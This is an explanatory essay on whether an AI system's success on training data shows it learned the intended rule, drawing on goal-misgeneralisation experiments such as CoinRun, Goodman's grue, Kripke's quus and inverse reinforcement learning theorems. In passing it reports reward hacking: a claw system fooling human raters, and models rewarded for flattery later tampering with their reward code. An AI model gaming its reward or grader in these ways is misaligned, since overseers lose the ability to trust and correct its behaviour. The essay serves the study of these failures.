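# Does agreement on training data show that an AI system has learned the intended rule?

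## Learned rules, intended rules and changed conditions

Developers train most current AI systems instead of programming their behaviour directly. They supply examples or feedback, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system until it scores well. The resulting system can do everything its designers wanted on the training data and still follow a different rule from the one they intended. The difference stays hidden as long as conditions stay the same. Researchers study this problem under several names, including spurious correlation, underspecification and, where the system competently pursues the wrong aim when conditions change, goal misgeneralisation.

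In the standard demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin ended the level and earned 10 points, the only reward in the game. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, too varied for it to succeed by memorising a few layouts. The coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Once the agent had become good at these levels, the researchers put it in levels where the coin was at a random reachable spot. It still handled the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022) got the same result at the AI laboratory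 DeepMind with a different training algorithm.

The agent earned points for getting the coin and for nothing else, so the reward was correct, and a designer watching the training levels would have seen no problem.

### What training adjusts

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. A large language model can have billions or even trillions of them, and nobody knows how to choose good values by hand. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) describes how developers instead start from random values and have the model predict the next word of a text. A separate algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times.

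Reinforcement learning, the method used to train the coin agent, relies on a score rather than a correct answer. The algorithm makes actions that led to higher scores more likely in future. In CoinRun, the network received the pixels of the screen as input and output a move. Over 200 million time steps, training favoured whatever moves had tended to lead to a coin.

This procedure uses only the network's outputs and their scores, and never compares the network's rule with the designers' rule. If two settings of the parameters produce the same moves in the training levels, they receive the same score, so the score gives no reason to prefer either one.

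Designers can watch a system's behaviour and read its scores. In principle they can also read every parameter and record the activity of every component, but as Quanta Magazine notes, these numbers do not explain the behaviour and are little help in predicting the response to a new prompt. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its models learn are inscrutable to their developers. Interpretability research, which studies the inside of networks, has recovered some of the procedures that models use for simple tasks. For systems as a whole, developers still cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

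### Intended rules, learned rules and rivals

The intended rule is the rule or goal the designers meant the system to follow, including in cases outside the training data. In CoinRun, the intended rule is "get the coin", wherever the coin is. The learned rule is the rule or objective that best describes what the trained system does, both inside and outside training. "Go to the right-hand end" describes the CoinRun agent much better than "get the coin" does. Langosco and colleagues call these the intended objective and the behavioural objective.

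A learned rule describes an agent's behaviour. Saying that an agent learned "go right" does not imply that its network stores a goal, or that the agent wishes for anything. Shah and colleagues make this point explicitly. They define a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well in a given setting, so the same behaviour can be consistent with several goals. In the training levels, the coin agent's behaviour was consistent with getting the coin, reaching the right-hand end and reaching the end wall.

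A rival rule fits the training data as well as the intended rule but gives different answers elsewhere. In Shah and colleagues' notation, *f*<sub>θ</sub> is the function that a network computes when its parameters have the values θ. Training may produce a rival rule if there are two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, for which *f*<sub>θ₁</sub> and *f*<sub>θ₂</sub> both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one a training run arrives at depends partly on chance, such as the random starting values, and partly on inductive bias, the tendency of a model and its training method to settle on some rules rather than others that fit equally well.

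Many rival rules rest on a proxy, a feature or sub-goal that goes together with the intended goal in training but may not do so later. In CoinRun, the proxy is the right-hand end of the level. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), for example, uses the word more broadly, for the whole training signal (loss function and data together) that stands in for what the designers want. The narrower sense is more useful for telling one rule from another.

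Telling the intended rule from a rival rule requires a discriminating case, which is a situation where the two rules require different behaviour. A level with the coin halfway along is a discriminating case for "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end", but the 100,000 training levels included no such case for these two rules.

### How conditions change

The training distribution is the range of situations in training and how often each occurs. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in testing or use. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes data by its attributes, such as the shape and colour of an object in a picture, and sorts shifts by how those attributes change.

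In the simplest case, an attribute of the input takes a value in use that had zero probability in training. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons.

The proportions can also change: every value occurred in training, but some occurred far less often than they will in use. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) describes a hypothetical model that learns to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays taken in summer, when the disease is rare, and is then used in winter. A sick patient's X-ray looks the same in both seasons, but more patients are sick in winter.

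Finally, two attributes that were correlated in training may stop being correlated. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies and deliberately chose wolf pictures that all had snow in them. The classifier then labeled pictures with snow as wolves and pictures without snow as huskies, regardless of the animal.

For a label and one other attribute, these cases are the building blocks of every possible shift. Wiles and colleagues derive this from the formula

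p(label) = Σ p(label | attribute) · p(attribute),

where the sum runs over the attribute's values. New inputs and changed proportions alter the second factor, and a broken correlation alters the first. Shifts outside the laboratory will usually mix them.

The coin test broke the correlation between the coin and the right-hand end of the level. Both were familiar to the agent, but a coin away from the end was not. This kind of shift can help show which rule a system has learned, because it separates the proxy (going right) from the goal (getting the coin). A new input does not necessarily do this. In a level where only the background colour was unfamiliar, "get the coin" and "go right" would still require the same moves.

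Designers do not always know which correlations in the training data they need to break. Shah and colleagues use the term "fixed" features for circumstances that stayed the same throughout training. In their hypothetical example, an assistant learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she tended to meet friends in restaurants. The rules "book what she prefers" and "book a restaurant" gave the same answer until the pandemic, when she wanted video calls instead. Cheap clean water and the absence of a world war are also fixed features, and there are too many such features for anyone to list.

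### Wrong goal, lost skill, wrong feedback

A system can do badly after a shift in two ways. In a capability failure, it does not pursue any goal competently. In goal misgeneralisation, it stays competent but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Shah and colleagues observed both in a single agent, whose task was to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot round the obstacles and lost points, even though it could observe the losses.

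The agent that followed the wrong bot ran up a large negative total, far worse than the 0 or 1 that an agent would usually have scored by doing nothing or moving at random. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a further reason to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from capability failure. Suppose a system plans with one component that predicts the results of its actions and another that estimates how good those results are. Better predictions should reduce incompetence. But if the estimates are skewed, better predictions only help the system pursue the wrong goal, so the usual remedy for capability failure may make goal misgeneralisation worse.

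Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal criterion for goal misgeneralisation, based on the path τ that the system follows in the new conditions. *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) is the probability of that path if it came from an agent pursuing one of a set of candidate goals, and *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ) is its probability if it came from a "device", a mechanism that maps observations to actions without any goal. The system has misgeneralised its goal if reward is low and *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) is on average greater than *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ). The criterion sorted the cases correctly in a small grid world, but Langosco and colleagues concede that it is hard to choose sensible prior odds over goals and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger settings. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further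 tuning would enable it to do the task. Otherwise, they count the failure as one of capability. Applying these criteria to large systems still requires a fair amount of judgement.

Goal misgeneralisation and capability failure can both occur even when the feedback is correct. With a badly specified reward, the feedback itself is wrong, because the grader (the person, program or model that scores the system's outputs) gives high marks to something the designers did not want. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that was meant to learn to grab a ball with a claw, with people rating its attempts. It learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp, and the people rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a more recent case. The company traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In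 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them.

A simple check is to score the unwanted behaviour by the original reward, which follows from a contrast that Langosco and colleagues draw in a footnote. The claw scores well, so the reward is at fault, while the coin agent scores badly because the reward was sound but the agent pursued a different goal. The faults can also combine. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes models that trained in environments where minor cheating, such as flattering the user, was rewarded. Some of them occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward.

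For commercial systems, the check may be impossible because records are lacking. OpenAI tuned InstructGPT, an early assistant model, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet the model gave detailed advice when asked about stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that few harmful questions came up during tuning, so "give an informative answer" fitted the training data as well as the intended rule did. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct.

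A system could learn a rule about the grader instead of the intended rule. The rule "do whatever the grader will score highly" fits any training data on which the grader favoured the intended behaviour. A system that follows this rule is reward-seeking, meaning that it bases its behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards rather than on what the designers intend.

### Three claims about a trained system

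When a system does well in training, its designer might make weaker or stronger claims about it. The weakest is that the system behaves as intended on inputs like its training data. This was true of the coin agent. A designer can easily check this claim by testing the system on held-out examples from the same source, such as new CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place.

A stronger claim is that the system behaves as intended across a stated wider range, such as all CoinRun levels with the coin in any reachable place. This was false of the coin agent, and testing it on more levels with the coin at the right would not have revealed the failure. Evidence for the claim has to come from the wider range itself, so the designer has to state that range; "it copes with new conditions" is too vague to test. *Alignment via Generalization* recommends testing on held-out proxies (in its wide sense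 of the word), which are measures of the intended objective that played no part in training, as well as on new examples of the old measure. Sometimes the designers cannot score the behaviour they care about at all. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses this problem for AI systems that do research whose quality is hard to judge. Good results on an easier substitute task are evidence only about the setting in which the system was evaluated, and nobody can directly measure how well they carry over to a task that nobody can evaluate.

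The strongest claim is that the system follows the intended rule, even in situations that no one has listed or tested. If this is true and the system stays competent, the two weaker claims are also true, but they do not imply the strongest one. For example, an agent in CoinRun might collect the coin wherever it is placed and still be following the rule "touch anything round and yellow". The difference would show only in a level with another round yellow object.

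Training scores cannot establish that a system has learned the intended rule. Rewards do not identify how a system produces its behaviour or how that behaviour will generalise, as *Position* (2026) argues in calling for tests that separate systems with similar rewards but different strategies. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find a particular object in a maze and then offered them unfamiliar pairs of objects. The training objective did not constrain the choice between them, yet a simple ranking of the objects, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training had given the agents definite preferences that their training scores did not reveal. Evidence that a system has learned the intended rule must therefore help distinguish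 that rule from its rivals, through tests designed to separate them, reasons to expect training to favour one over another, or examination of the network.

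## What agreement on training data establishes

Agreement on data can establish the weakest of the three claims about a trained system, that it behaves as intended on inputs like its training data. It can even put a number on that claim. Suppose a designer draws *n* cases independently from the training distribution, keeps them out of training, and finds that the system gets all of them right. If its true error rate on that distribution is *p*, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The designer can then ask how large *p* would have to be for this probability to fall to 5%:

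(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no errors in 10,000 cases, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 0.03%. The "95%" means that a system with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a mistake.

The cases must be independent. Ten thousand consecutive frames from one CoinRun level provide far less evidence than 10,000 separate levels. The system must also not have trained on the cases, because training selects for success on them, and selection weakens the bound. Suppose a designer tests *k* finished systems on the same cases and keeps one that makes no errors. A bound that allows for this choice is ln(*k*/0.05)/*n*, which is about 0.08% for 100 systems and 10,000 cases. Training selects from far more candidates. A network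 with a million 32-bit parameters has 2<sup>32,000,000</sup> possible settings, and using that number for *k* gives a bound far above 100%, which rules out no error rate. Sharper bounds for training data exist, but they require more information than the score. In practice, designers rely on held-out cases, and "agreement" below includes success on those.

### Rare cases

An error rate is an average over the training distribution, so a system can get a whole category of cases wrong and still have a very low one. Suppose the intended rule and a rival rule require different behaviour in 1 case in 20,000. A system that follows the rival gets every one of these discriminating cases wrong, yet its error rate is only 0.005%, a sixth of the bound above. The chance that 10,000 draws include none of them is

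(1 − 1/20,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ e<sup>−0.5</sup> ≈ 61%.

The system would probably get a perfect score on the test. If a distribution shift then makes these cases 30% of inputs, the error rate rises 6,000-fold to 30%. The bound was correct, but it applied only to the original distribution.

Drawing more data from the same source is a slow way to find a case that distinguishes the intended rule from an alternative. The designer would need about 60,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing even one. In the CoinRun training levels, the probability of such a case was zero, so no number of draws would have produced one.

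### Why further agreement does not help

Let *I* be the hypothesis that the system learned the intended rule, *R* the hypothesis that it learned a particular rival, and *D* its behaviour on the training data. Bayes's theorem, in its odds form, gives

P(*I* | *D*) / P(*R* | *D*) = [P(*D* | *I*) / P(*D* | *R*)] × [P(*I*) / P(*R*)].

The odds between the two hypotheses after training equal the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than the other. Both rules require the same behaviour in every training case, so they predict the data equally well and the ratio is 1. If the odds in favour of the intended rule were 4 to 1 before training, they are still 4 to 1 after a hundred million successes.

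Success in training makes the intended rule more probable, so it is easy to overlook that it also makes a rival rule that fits the same data more probable. Suppose a designer starts with a probability of 40% for the intended rule, 10% for the rival and 50% for the system learning nothing useful. Good results eliminate the last possibility, which doubles the other two probabilities to 80% and 20%.

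The argument applies only to rules that predict the data equally well. Some alternatives are looser than the intended rule, allowing several actions where it allows one. If a looser rule permits two equally likely moves at each of 20 points, and the system always makes the one that the intended rule requires, the likelihood ratio is 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million to one in favour of the intended rule. Training data can therefore be strong evidence against a looser rule, but not against one that requires exactly the same moves, a limit that the theorems on ambiguous training in the next section make more precise. Favouring one such rule over another requires either knowledge of what training tends to favour, which supplies the starting odds, or new tests, which can change them.

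### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same problem about human reasoning in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). All the emeralds people have examined so far were green, so they expect the next one to be green too. Goodman invented a rival predicate, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody does. If *t* is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for any emerald first examined after *t*.

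Whether "grue" or "green" looks artificial depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Goodman used this point to answer the objection that "grue" should be rejected because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a second predicate, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise, so for that speaker "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date.

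Goodman's solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in successful predictions many times and "grue" hardly ever, and they should prefer the predicate with the longer record. This seems right as a description of what people do, but it is weaker as a justification because it does not explain why familiar predicates should fit the future. It also applies poorly to trained networks. The CoinRun agent had no language and no record of predictions in which "coin" or "right-hand end" was the better established term. A language model has presumably learned much of human vocabulary from its training text, which is some reason to expect it to generalise by "green" rather than "grue". But the unintended rules that cause trouble often use entrenched predicates too. InstructGPT may have learned to be informative when its designers wanted it to be helpful and harmless, and all three are ordinary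 words.

Another reply is that green and grue are symmetrical only in an artificial example that leaves out the rest of what we know about the world. The colour of emeralds depends on their chemistry and on the wavelengths they reflect, and a speaker of the "grue" language would have to rework much of physics to match. This is a good reason to expect green emeralds, but it draws on knowledge from outside the emerald sample, so in Bayes's terms it belongs to the starting odds.

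The puzzle matters in practice because real agents have learned a rival rule, "Go to the right-hand end". This rule needs no date or contrived vocabulary, unlike the one that predicts blue emeralds, which nobody has seriously believed.

### Plus and quus

Goodman took the meaning of "green" for granted and asked which prediction the evidence supports. The argument in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) questions meaning itself, so it applies to the designers as well as the system. Kripke drew it from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work without endorsing it. Most early commentators rejected it as a reading of Wittgenstein, according to Verheggen in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. But many philosophers went on to treat it as a serious problem in its own right, and its main questions are still unresolved.

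Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic objects that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has done agrees with both functions. They never considered this case, so they cannot reply that they once told themselves to answer 125. In a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke notes that they gave themselves "only a finite number of examples". The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125 and disputes only which function the person's word stood for. Ordinary words raise the same difficulty. Kripke imagines that by "table" someone meant *tabair*, which is either a table anywhere except the base of the Eiffel Tower or a chair found there. If the person has never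 seen a table at the Eiffel Tower, all their past uses of the word fit both meanings.

The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function the person meant, which is a stronger claim than that nobody can find out. Miller defends the usual reading of the argument in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024). On this reading, the sceptic allows the speaker complete access to their own mental life, behaviour and social history, and claims that even an omniscient being would find nothing there to separate plus from quus. The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg thinks the argument starts instead from the speaker's inability to know that 125 is the right way to go on, though it reaches the same conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* separates two demands in the challenge. An answer must identify a fact that makes it true that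 the speaker meant plus, and that fact must also settle what the speaker *ought* to answer in new cases, not just what they will answer.

Leaving aside any deliberate randomness, a trained network's parameters fix an output for every input it can receive, so there is a fact about which function it computes, even if nobody knows it. This removes part of the sceptic's puzzle. But the parameters do not determine which outputs are mistakes. Kripke made this point about calculating machines, which can wear out or have faulty wiring. Whether a particular output is a malfunction depends on what the designer intended, and the sceptic can then ask what fact determines the designer's intention.

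### Can anything settle which rule it was?

The main replies to Kripke's sceptic all rely on something besides the past examples. One reply is that plus is simpler than quus, which needs an extra clause. *The paradox and the solution* (2020), a course handout on Kripke's argument, explains his response to this reply by comparing meaning with electrons. Physicists cannot observe electrons directly, so they choose the simplest hypothesis that explains what they can observe. A being that could see electrons would not need to. Simplicity helps people discover a fact that already exists, and the sceptic denies that there is any such fact about meaning. The philosopher James Shaw, whose reply Verheggen summarises, gives regularity a larger role. Addition is the most regular way to continue the sums that people have done, and for Shaw this is part of what makes it true that they meant addition.

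There is a fact about what a network computes, so Kripke's objection to simplicity is much weaker here. Simplicity is reasonable evidence of which function the network computes, as long as training favours simple functions and the designer measures simplicity in the way relevant to training. But it may well be evidence for a rule the designer did not intend. "Go right" is arguably simpler than "get the coin", because an agent can follow it without recognising a coin.

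A more direct reply is that the speaker had a disposition to answer 125 to 68 + 57, even though they had never met the question, and perhaps this is enough to show that they meant plus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three objections from Kripke. First, dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime. A person's dispositions therefore also fit a function that agrees with addition up to that point and gives 5 beyond it. Second, people have dispositions to make mistakes. If someone regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5 and 11 to 6 + 6, we would like to say that they mean addition but do it badly. If their responses determine what they mean, however, they must mean something else. Kripke's third and chief objection is that a description of what a person will answer doesn't establish what they ought to answer, which an account of meaning has to do.

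Jackman argues in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* that these objections work only against a crude version of the reply. A better version takes all of a person's dispositions together. Someone might call a raccoon a "cat" in bad light, but they would call it a raccoon from closer up and would deny that cats turn into raccoons when approached. The first response is a mistake because it conflicts with others that are more firmly held. Jackman also answers the objection that dispositions are finite. A person adding 1 to an enormously long number that ends in 7 will change the 7 to an 8 without looking at the digits in front. Since they do not check how large the number is, it would be odd to interpret them as following a function that departs from addition at some very large number. Jackman admits that this is only a start, and that subtler alternatives, such as a function that gives answers one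 digit off for very large numbers, are harder to exclude.

This reply is the most useful of them for judging trained systems. A learned rule summarises what a system is disposed to do, and only the intended rule sets what it ought to do, so Kripke's chief objection does not apply to the learned rule. Jackman's treatment of mistakes also resembles the way researchers separate capability failures from goal misgeneralisation. If the CoinRun agent runs into one enemy but avoids almost all the others, it has made a mistake, but if it runs past the coin in level after level, it is following a different rule. However, anyone who appeals to dispositions has conceded that the training record alone does not show which rule the system learned.

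Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, appeals to shared practice. On this view, no fact about the individual makes it true that she means plus, but other people are entitled to say that she does when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Teachers correct a pupil who answers 5, and a pupil who keeps giving the expected answers comes to count as someone who can add. Wright (1984) accepts that a community can supply a "thinner" standard of correctness in this way, but holds that it ultimately does no better than a lone speaker on objective meaning. One reason to think so is that the community has also done only finitely many sums, all of which fit some version of quus with a higher threshold.

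The people who rate and correct an AI model are a community of this sort. Their agreement gives a usable standard for the kinds of cases they deal with. If none of them has encountered a case, there may not yet be any agreement for the model to match.

### When the designers have no answer

If someone had asked the CoinRun designers before training whether the agent should go for the coin or the wall, they would have said the coin.

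In other cases the intention itself is unsettled. Jackman points out that the way people use "red" and "table" does not determine exactly where red ends, or how many atoms one can remove from a table before it stops being one, and few people regard this as a defect. Wittgenstein said something similar about mathematics in a lecture quoted in *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment* (Perez Escobar and Sarikaya, 2024). He imagines training someone to use a formula for cases below 100, and then asks, "Do I mind what you do at 100? Perhaps not." If the teacher does not mind, there is no intended rule for that case for the pupil to discover.

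The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for cases where features that formed a single concept in old conditions no longer occur together in new ones. Suppose a classifier is trained on smiling faces that all have a red bar under them and frowning faces that all have a blue one. Expression and colour sort the faces identically until someone shows the classifier a smiling face above a blue bar. In this example, the designers could easily say whether they wanted it to classify by expression or colour.

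But the designers' own concepts can also turn out to be ambiguous in new cases. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person's heart and brain stopped working for good at nearly the same time, and "dead" covered both. Mechanical ventilators then made it possible to keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain had permanently ceased to function. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed that doctors should count such patients as dead, and legislators and courts then had to take a position. It seems implausible that a doctor in 1900 had already meant one thing or the other. If a system had been trained on that doctor's judgements, its answer in the ventilator case could neither have matched nor violated the doctor's intention, because the doctor had no intention about such cases.

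Perez Escobar and Sarikaya build a general account of alignment on considerations like these. They argue that words and formulas never fully determine their own use, and that people follow rules in similar ways because they share a psychological, social and cultural background, which includes their training. People therefore have an alignment problem among themselves, though they mostly cope with it. A computer executes formal instructions without this background unless someone supplies it. The two philosophers therefore doubt that designers can solve the problem by forbidding bad outcomes one at a time or by listing everything that matters. For example, a machine that has to store oranges as efficiently as possible may squash them. If someone adds a rule against squashing, the machine will use the next most efficient plan, which may be bad in a way nobody thought to mention. Perez Escobar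 and Sarikaya recommend training on examples of how people use a rule in context, with variety in both the data and the teams that produce them.

Varied examples should eliminate some rival rules, so the advice is sensible within limits. The support for it is conceptual, along with the fact that some existing methods already fit the framework. It includes no experiment in which the approach produced a better learned rule. The framework also treats alignment as matching performance and sets aside shared values or mental states. Success in this sense would therefore support a claim about behaviour on some range of inputs, but would not show that the system follows the intended rule everywhere.

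More varied data can also expose disagreement that a narrower dataset would have hidden. Perez Escobar and Sarikaya discuss the Moral Machine experiment, a worldwide survey about what self-driving cars should do when a crash is unavoidable. Respondents largely agreed on sparing humans over animals, but people in one cluster of countries had a much stronger preference for sparing women than people elsewhere did. A car trained on all the answers would learn some rule for these crashes, but not one that all the respondents had meant. Similarly, two engineers on a design team may agree on the label of every training example and discover at the first unforeseen case that they had different rules in mind.

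The obvious remedy is to ask the designers what they meant. Miller notes in a discussion of Wright's work that people normally speak with authority about their own intentions, although their later conduct can overturn what they say. If someone says they mean addition but then confidently answers 5 whenever the numbers get large, they did not mean addition. The designers' word is therefore good evidence about cases they had foreseen, but their answer about an unforeseen case may be a new decision rather than a report of an old intention. Such a decision is legitimate and often the only option, but designers who make it after seeing what the system did may be tempted to approve the behaviour. Wittgenstein observed that if whatever seems right to someone is right, it makes no sense to speak of "right" at all, and a standard that designers adjust to fit the system's behaviour has the same weakness.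 They can avoid this by writing down their answers before the test and marking the cases on which they have no view. In those cases it is neither true nor false that the system follows the intended rule, but the designers can still check that it does something acceptable, such as stopping to ask.

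## Formal limits on predicting behaviour in new conditions

Designers who have decided what they want a system to do must still use its observed behaviour to predict what it will do in new conditions. Several theorems limit what can be predicted this way. Most of them assume advantages that real designers lack, such as unlimited data or a system that never makes mistakes, and even then the predictions can fail.

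### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out the reward behind an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that many different rewards can fit the same behaviour, even in the easiest case, where the agent behaves optimally in a known environment.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition that such a reward has to meet. Let *R* list the reward in each state. *P*<sub>π</sub> contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy π (its rule for choosing actions), and *P*<sub>a</sub> contains the same probabilities for an agent that takes action *a* instead. The number γ, which is below 1, discounts later rewards. The policy is optimal for *R* if and only if, for every action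 *a*,

(*P*<sub>π</sub> − *P*<sub>a</sub>)(*I* − γ*P*<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*R* ≥ 0.

The product (*I* − γ*P*<sub>π</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>*R* is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state onwards. The condition therefore requires that no action lead to a higher expected total than the one the agent chose. A whole region of rewards satisfies such a set of inequalities, and it always includes *R* = 0, because all actions are equally good when every reward is zero.

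Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change what an agent should do in any environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. They call a more serious problem experimental unidentifiability, in which two rewards fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square *x*. Square *x* may be the only one with a reward, or square *y* may have one too, which the agent collects whenever it lies on the way.

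An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by moving the walls. In Amin and Singh's example, this shows that the agent prefers *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is no more than 4. They also prove that an experimenter who can build any environment needs relatively few, since the number grows only as log(*d*/ε) for *d* states and a precision of ε. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best state and the worst. The experimenter infers the state's value from the odds at which the agent switches. With only one environment, the error can remain large. In simulated 10-by-10 mazes with one square worth 10 and five worth 1, the best single-maze method still had an error of more than 5 on its worst square.

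The positive result requires an agent that behaves optimally in every environment it meets and an experimenter who can change the environment freely. Designers have something like this control in a video game, but much less of it with a system that will work in hospitals or write software.

Ambiguity about the reward does not always matter. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds, including expert demonstrations and people's comparisons of two pieces of behaviour. While the environment stays the same, most of these kinds of data are enough to find optimal behaviour, because optimising any reward that fits the data produces it.

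When the environment changes, the old data may no longer limit what an action could be worth. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and the data show only that its average reward is 5. The two outcomes could be worth 5 each, or 10 and 0, or 0 and 10. If the action later always leads to A, it could be worth 5, 10 or 0, and we cannot tell which from the old data. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of the outcomes have changed, a reward that fits such data perfectly can assign the action any expected value. The proof assumes that rewards depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself, as they naturally do in many tasks, including getting to a coin.

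### Why simplicity is not enough

An agent may also plan badly. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin could be planning well to reach the right-hand end, or trying to reach the coin but planning with a systematic bias towards walls. Armstrong and Mindermann study this kind of ambiguity in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), mainly as a problem for machines that learn what people want by watching them.

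A planner *p* is any function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it includes all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer who knows the policy π looks for a pair (*p*, *R*) such that *p*(*R*) = π. Every reward has at least one planner that completes the pair, the trivial one that ignores the reward and always returns π. Observing the agent in more environments does not help identify the reward, because an unknown bias can account for whatever the agent does in them.

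The usual remedy would be to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code can turn the policy into a pair that explains nothing, such as the planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero, or a short-sighted planner with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does. These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

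Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If we take a sensible pair of planner and reward function, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse it back before planning, the policy stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. An agent that values coins and plans to maximise its reward is therefore about as simple as one that disvalues coins and plans to minimise its reward, and both seek coins.

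Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. The other results depend on the programming language, since the reasonable pair could have the shortest program in a contrived language. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, a problem much like the one about speakers who grew up with "grue".

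These results assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so there is no behaviour left to predict. They concern how to separate the goal from the mistakes in that behaviour, so simplicity may still be evidence of which function a network computes. To make that separation, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as a view of what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People share many of these assumptions, so they often agree about each other's motives. Shah and colleagues' test of whether a system is capable of a task relies on one such assumption.

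### Goals that agree throughout training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define goal misgeneralisation mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They model the environment as a causal network that includes the agent's decision and a utility *U*, the score used in training. A distribution shift σ replaces the probabilities of some variables. *S* is the set of distributions available for training, usually much smaller than the set of all possible shifts.

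In this framework, an agent is a function that returns a policy for each shift. It is robustly capable if that policy is always optimal. No real system is this good, but the idealisation rules out incompetence, so any failure must come from the agent's goal.

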